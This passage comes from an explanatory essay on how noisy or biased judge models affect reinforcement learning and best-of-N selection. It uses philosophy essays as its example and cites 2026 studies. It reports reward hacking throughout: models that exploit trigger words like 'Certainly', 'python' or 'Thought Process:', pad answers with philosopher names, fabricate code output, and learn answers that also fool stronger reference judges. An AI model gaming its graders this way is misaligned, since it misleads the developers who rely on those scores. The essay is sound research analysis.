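As long as J is positive, p eventually falls to zero, so noise affects how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. When the researchers trained a small model on Python tasks with artificial errors, it improved when J was above zero and got worse when J was below zero. Their analysis also found that, among the good kinds of answer, whichever the model gives most often at the start gradually displaces the others. A reward that passed every sound essay on free will could therefore still produce a model that always argued the same way.

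Real training runs stop before noise has lost its effect. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the Python experiments, a model trained without reward errors scored 20.8. With J at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. According to *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), noise also lowers the level the model eventually reaches if training includes a fixed penalty for moving away from the original model, because noise weakens the reward signal but not the penalty.

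Improvement under a noisy reward doesn't prove that the reward was informative. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised a maths model's accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why. Training may have strengthened habits the model already had, or its earlier training data may have included the test questions.

### How an expert's slips become a judge's habits

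If experts graded every new answer themselves, their slips would stay random. But a judge model learns from a limited number of labels and applies anything it has learned wrongly to every new text. In the earlier example, one expert's errors had a variance of 36, while those of a model trained on 500 of that expert's grades had a variance of about 8. The model's errors are smaller, but they depend on features of the text, so they recur in other texts with the same features.

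Suppose the expert was in a generous mood when grading several essays that named many philosophers, and the judge learned to add 3 points per name. Student essays name two philosophers on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so this adds only 9 to the variance of the judge's errors, and the judge could look much more accurate than the expert on these essays. But a model that learns to name ten philosophers gains 24 points over the average essay without arguing any better. The model can't exploit the expert's moods this way, because nothing in the text predicts them.

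Researchers call this reward hacking, which *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines as learning to cater to the training judge's preferences. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared it with random error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check perfectly, and deliberately added errors to the checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final result.

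The outcome was different when the checker passed any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it at the start and still mostly worked through the sum. When it was "python", the model wrote imitation computer code and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for an accurate checker. The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the outcome, because training could collapse even if few answers contained the word at first.

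Another version of the checker accepted answers that were nearly right. After about 50 steps it accepted almost every answer, so almost all of them received the same reward and learning stalled. A philosophy judge that gave full marks to nearly sound arguments could have the same effect.

Training does not exploit every fixed error. A trigger word that worked only half the time made no difference in the same set of experiments. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for planting known biases in judges that use rubrics. Gupta and Joshi report that, in research of this kind, training exploited six of eight planted biases after 68 to 478 steps.

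Models also exploit grading mistakes that nobody planted. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, using a judge that ticked off criteria on a rubric. At regular intervals, three stronger judges checked the criteria it had newly credited. When the training judge was GPT-4o-mini, a weak model, all three rejected 39% of the new medical credits at the start and 65% at the end. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

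Both judges often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, or when they could infer a claim the answer never made. LMCA's expert raters had similar trouble with critiques that only hint at a good objection, so a judge trained on their labels might learn to reward such critiques.

Using a stronger judge in training did not make up for gaps in the rubric. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the original model's on 78% of prompts. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate, concise and relevant. A philosophy rubric with the criterion "considers an objection" would encourage the same problem, because a weak objection also satisfies it.

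### Choosing the best of 16

A simpler way to use a judge is to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose a model writes 16 essays, and the true scores and the judge's errors both follow a bell curve. The best of the 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations better than a typical essay. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.71 with the true scores, as one expert's grades do in the earlier example, then

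real gain = correlation × gain from perfect selection = 0.71 × 1.77 = 1.25 standard deviations

If true scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, the winning essay is about 7.5 points better than average, instead of the 10.6 it would be if grades were perfectly reliable. Its grade is about 15 points above average, because grades vary more than true scores, so half of its apparent lead is luck.

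Under these assumptions, generating more essays always helps. It can stop helping if the errors in the judge's scores have heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are rare but more common than in a bell curve. As more essays are generated, the highest scores then increasingly go to ordinary essays that the judge has greatly overrated. Suppose 1% of essays contain a phrase that makes the judge give full marks regardless of quality, and no other essay gets full marks. Whenever any of these essays are present, one of them gets the top score, and on average it is no better than a typical essay.

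| Essays generated | Real gain with a perfect judge | Real gain with bell-curve errors | Real gain if 1% of essays fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.65 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 2.15 | 0.01 |

The two imperfect judges are hard to tell apart when there are only a few essays to choose from, but with 500, one of them is almost useless. Training can act like selection from a very large number of answers, because it makes high-scoring answers more common and then selects again. Some real judge models have blind spots like this. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:", a phrase that the judge had accepted as a correct answer.

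In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured the gain from selecting among real answers to 5,000 prompts. GPT-5 scored four answers to each prompt, and its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. But choosing the answer it scored highest captured only 21% of the gain from perfect selection. Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts, such as some prompts getting worse answers overall. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of pairs of answers were tied.

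Landesberg then tested five judges on 500 of the prompts. If scores follow a bell curve, the share of the possible gain should equal the correlation within prompts, and the results are close to that.

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
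| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The experiment involved no training, but GRPO also compares answers to the same prompt, so a judge's correlation across essays on different questions overstates its value as a source of rewards. If the 16 essays in the example all answered one question and their true scores had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 6, while the judge's errors stayed the same, the correlation would fall to 0.45 and the real gain would fall from 7.5 points to 2.4. LMCA's ranking measure compares critiques of the same position, so it is more informative about training than LMCA's overall correlation.

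In a test with pairs of answers, the judge achieved 21% of the possible gain when it scored each answer separately and 61% when it compared the two directly. The advantage of direct comparison disappeared in a stricter test with four answers and a fixed computing budget.

### Cheap judges

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* that training can succeed with inexpensive, imperfect judges. They picked 12 judge models from 52 candidates and used them to train small models on medical tasks, and in some cases legal and financial ones. Three leading models served as reference judges, used both to measure how often each training judge was right about individual criteria and to score the trained models' answers. These are the results for some of the judges when a model with 8 billion parameters was trained on medical tasks. Agreement is an F1 score, which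 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false positives and false negatives.

| Judge used for training | Agreement with reference judges | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| No training | – | 0.33 |

Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference judges equally often, but rewards from one greatly improved the model being trained, while rewards from the other ruined it. The researchers couldn't explain the failure. The weakest judge, LFM2 24B, did more harm to a smaller model, whose answers shrank from about 800 tokens (word fragments) to one token.

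"Good enough" here means close to the best judge in the experiment. Gemma 4 26B came within about one point of the best on average across all the tasks, and grading with it cost about 99% less than grading with the reference judges. But the researchers did not train a model with a reference judge, repeat runs to see how much the results vary by chance, or test for reward hacking. On the legal and financial tasks, answers more than doubled in length until many hit the limit, and the study doesn't show whether the extra text was useful. The results give good reason not to choose a judge by agreement alone, but they are only weak evidence that errors in rewards are harmless.

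### Several judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tried to improve rewards by combining two judges. They trained a small model to answer medical questions and scored it on the same kind of benchmark.

| Source of rewards | Trained model's score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged | 0.307 |
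| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged, without disputed answers | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence, without disputed answers | 0.364 |

Plain averaging did worse than DeepSeek alone. The confidence weights come from the probabilities that a judge gives to each rating from 1 to 5. If one judge puts all its probability on 4, its weight is 1. If the other splits its probability equally between 2 and 4, its average is 3, its variance is 1 and its weight is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. The combined rating is 3.67, compared with 3.5 under plain averaging. Weighting did not beat the best single judge on its own.

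The largest gains came from ignoring disputed answers. When the judges' ratings of an answer differed by more than 1.2 points, the researchers replaced its reward with the group's average, so that the answer had no effect on training. This removed about 5% of answers from the Gemini and DeepSeek run. But the method was sensitive to the cut-off. On a smaller test set, the score was 0.314 with no filter, 0.273 with 2% of answers removed, and 0.330 with 5% removed. Removing 2% of answers seems unlikely to lower the score that much, so differences between runs may partly explain the results. On science questions, the gain over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

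In philosophy, the filter could remove the most interesting work. If one judge had learned the consequentialists' marks for the essays on lying and the other had learned the Kantians', the filter would ignore both essays that take a side. Training only on comparisons that all the schools agree about would have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues warn that the filter could discard cases where one judge correctly notices a problem that the other misses.

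The filter also lets through any error that both judges make, such as overrating polished prose. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading judges shared so many errors that they were worth only about two independent votes.

### Judges that state their uncertainty

A judge is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it rates as 80% likely to be correct are correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used calibrated probabilities as rewards in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. Their judge, built by their own company, answers a multiple-choice question about each solution, such as whether its final answer is correct. They adjusted its probabilities using 1,024 labelled solutions from other models, then trained a small model on maths problems without showing the judge the correct answers.

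| Source of rewards | Accuracy on new maths problems |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random rewards | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge built on the same model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

Training on the calibrated judge's rewards worked about as well as training on the answer key. The random rewards provide the control that *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* lacks, and they show that training alone explains little of the gain. But the calibrated judge's lead over the ordinary judge could be due to chance, and the experiment covers one training run per reward, on one small model.

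Calibration lets a judge influence training less when its confidence is low. Two answers with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 change the model much less than two with 0.95 and 0.05. This works because Agnihotri and Kapoor left out GRPO's usual division by the spread of the rewards, which would have given both pairs the same effect.

However, the adjustment can't change which of two answers scores higher, so a calibrated judge still needs to be good at telling better answers from worse ones. Landesberg found that adjustments of this kind raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left the gain from selection almost unchanged.

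The calibration also failed on problems that the model in training usually got wrong. The judge gave solutions to these problems an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The model still improved, but it reached only 74.1%, while a model trained on the same problems with the answer key reached 75.3%. A developer who calibrated a philosophy judge on undergraduate essays could expect similar trouble with original work.

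In philosophy, it is also unclear what the probabilities should match. A developer could calibrate a judge to predict what share of experts would accept an argument and check those predictions against more labels. But a reward of 0.5 could then mean that every expert finds the argument borderline, or that half find it excellent and half hopeless.

### How far the results carry over to philosophy

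The results about random error should hold for philosophical writing, because they follow from arithmetic that applies to any subject. Exploitable errors are probably at least as serious there, because a judge has no answer key to check an essay against.

The way these experiments detect harm carries over least well to philosophical writing. Most of them compare the training judge with a stronger judge, assuming that the stronger one is closer to the truth. That assumption is uncertain even in factual subjects. In the study of cheap judges, the three reference judges all agreed on only 81.5% of the medical criteria.

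Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, where judges decided whether a source was relevant to a claim and whether it supported the claim. Six judges made each decision, and a human settled the 378 cases on which they disagreed. In those cases, individual judges agreed with the human on 38% to 85% of relevance questions and 43% to 67% of support questions. These judges could at least consult the source, which a judge of philosophical arguments can't do.

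Answers that fool the judge used in training may also fool the stronger reference judge. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model trained with judges that reasoned before scoring learned to produce answers that also fooled the reference judge, winning 89.6% of comparisons in creative writing. Checking for a gap between the two judges' scores would not have revealed the problem. Creative writing, like philosophy, has no answer key, so this result is a more relevant warning for philosophy than the maths experiments.

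Human experts could provide a more independent check, even though their individual grades are unreliable. Suppose experts grade 100 essays written before training and 100 written after, mixed together and unlabelled. With a variance of 72 for a single grade, as in the earlier example, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(72/100 + 72/100), or 1.2 points, so an improvement of 3 points or more would usually be detectable. If the judge's scores rose by 10 points and the experts' by 1, most of the apparent progress would be reward hacking.

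The experts would need to come from several schools of thought, and the developer would need to look at each school's average separately, since a gain of 8 points with consequentialists could hide a loss of 8 with Kantians in the overall average.
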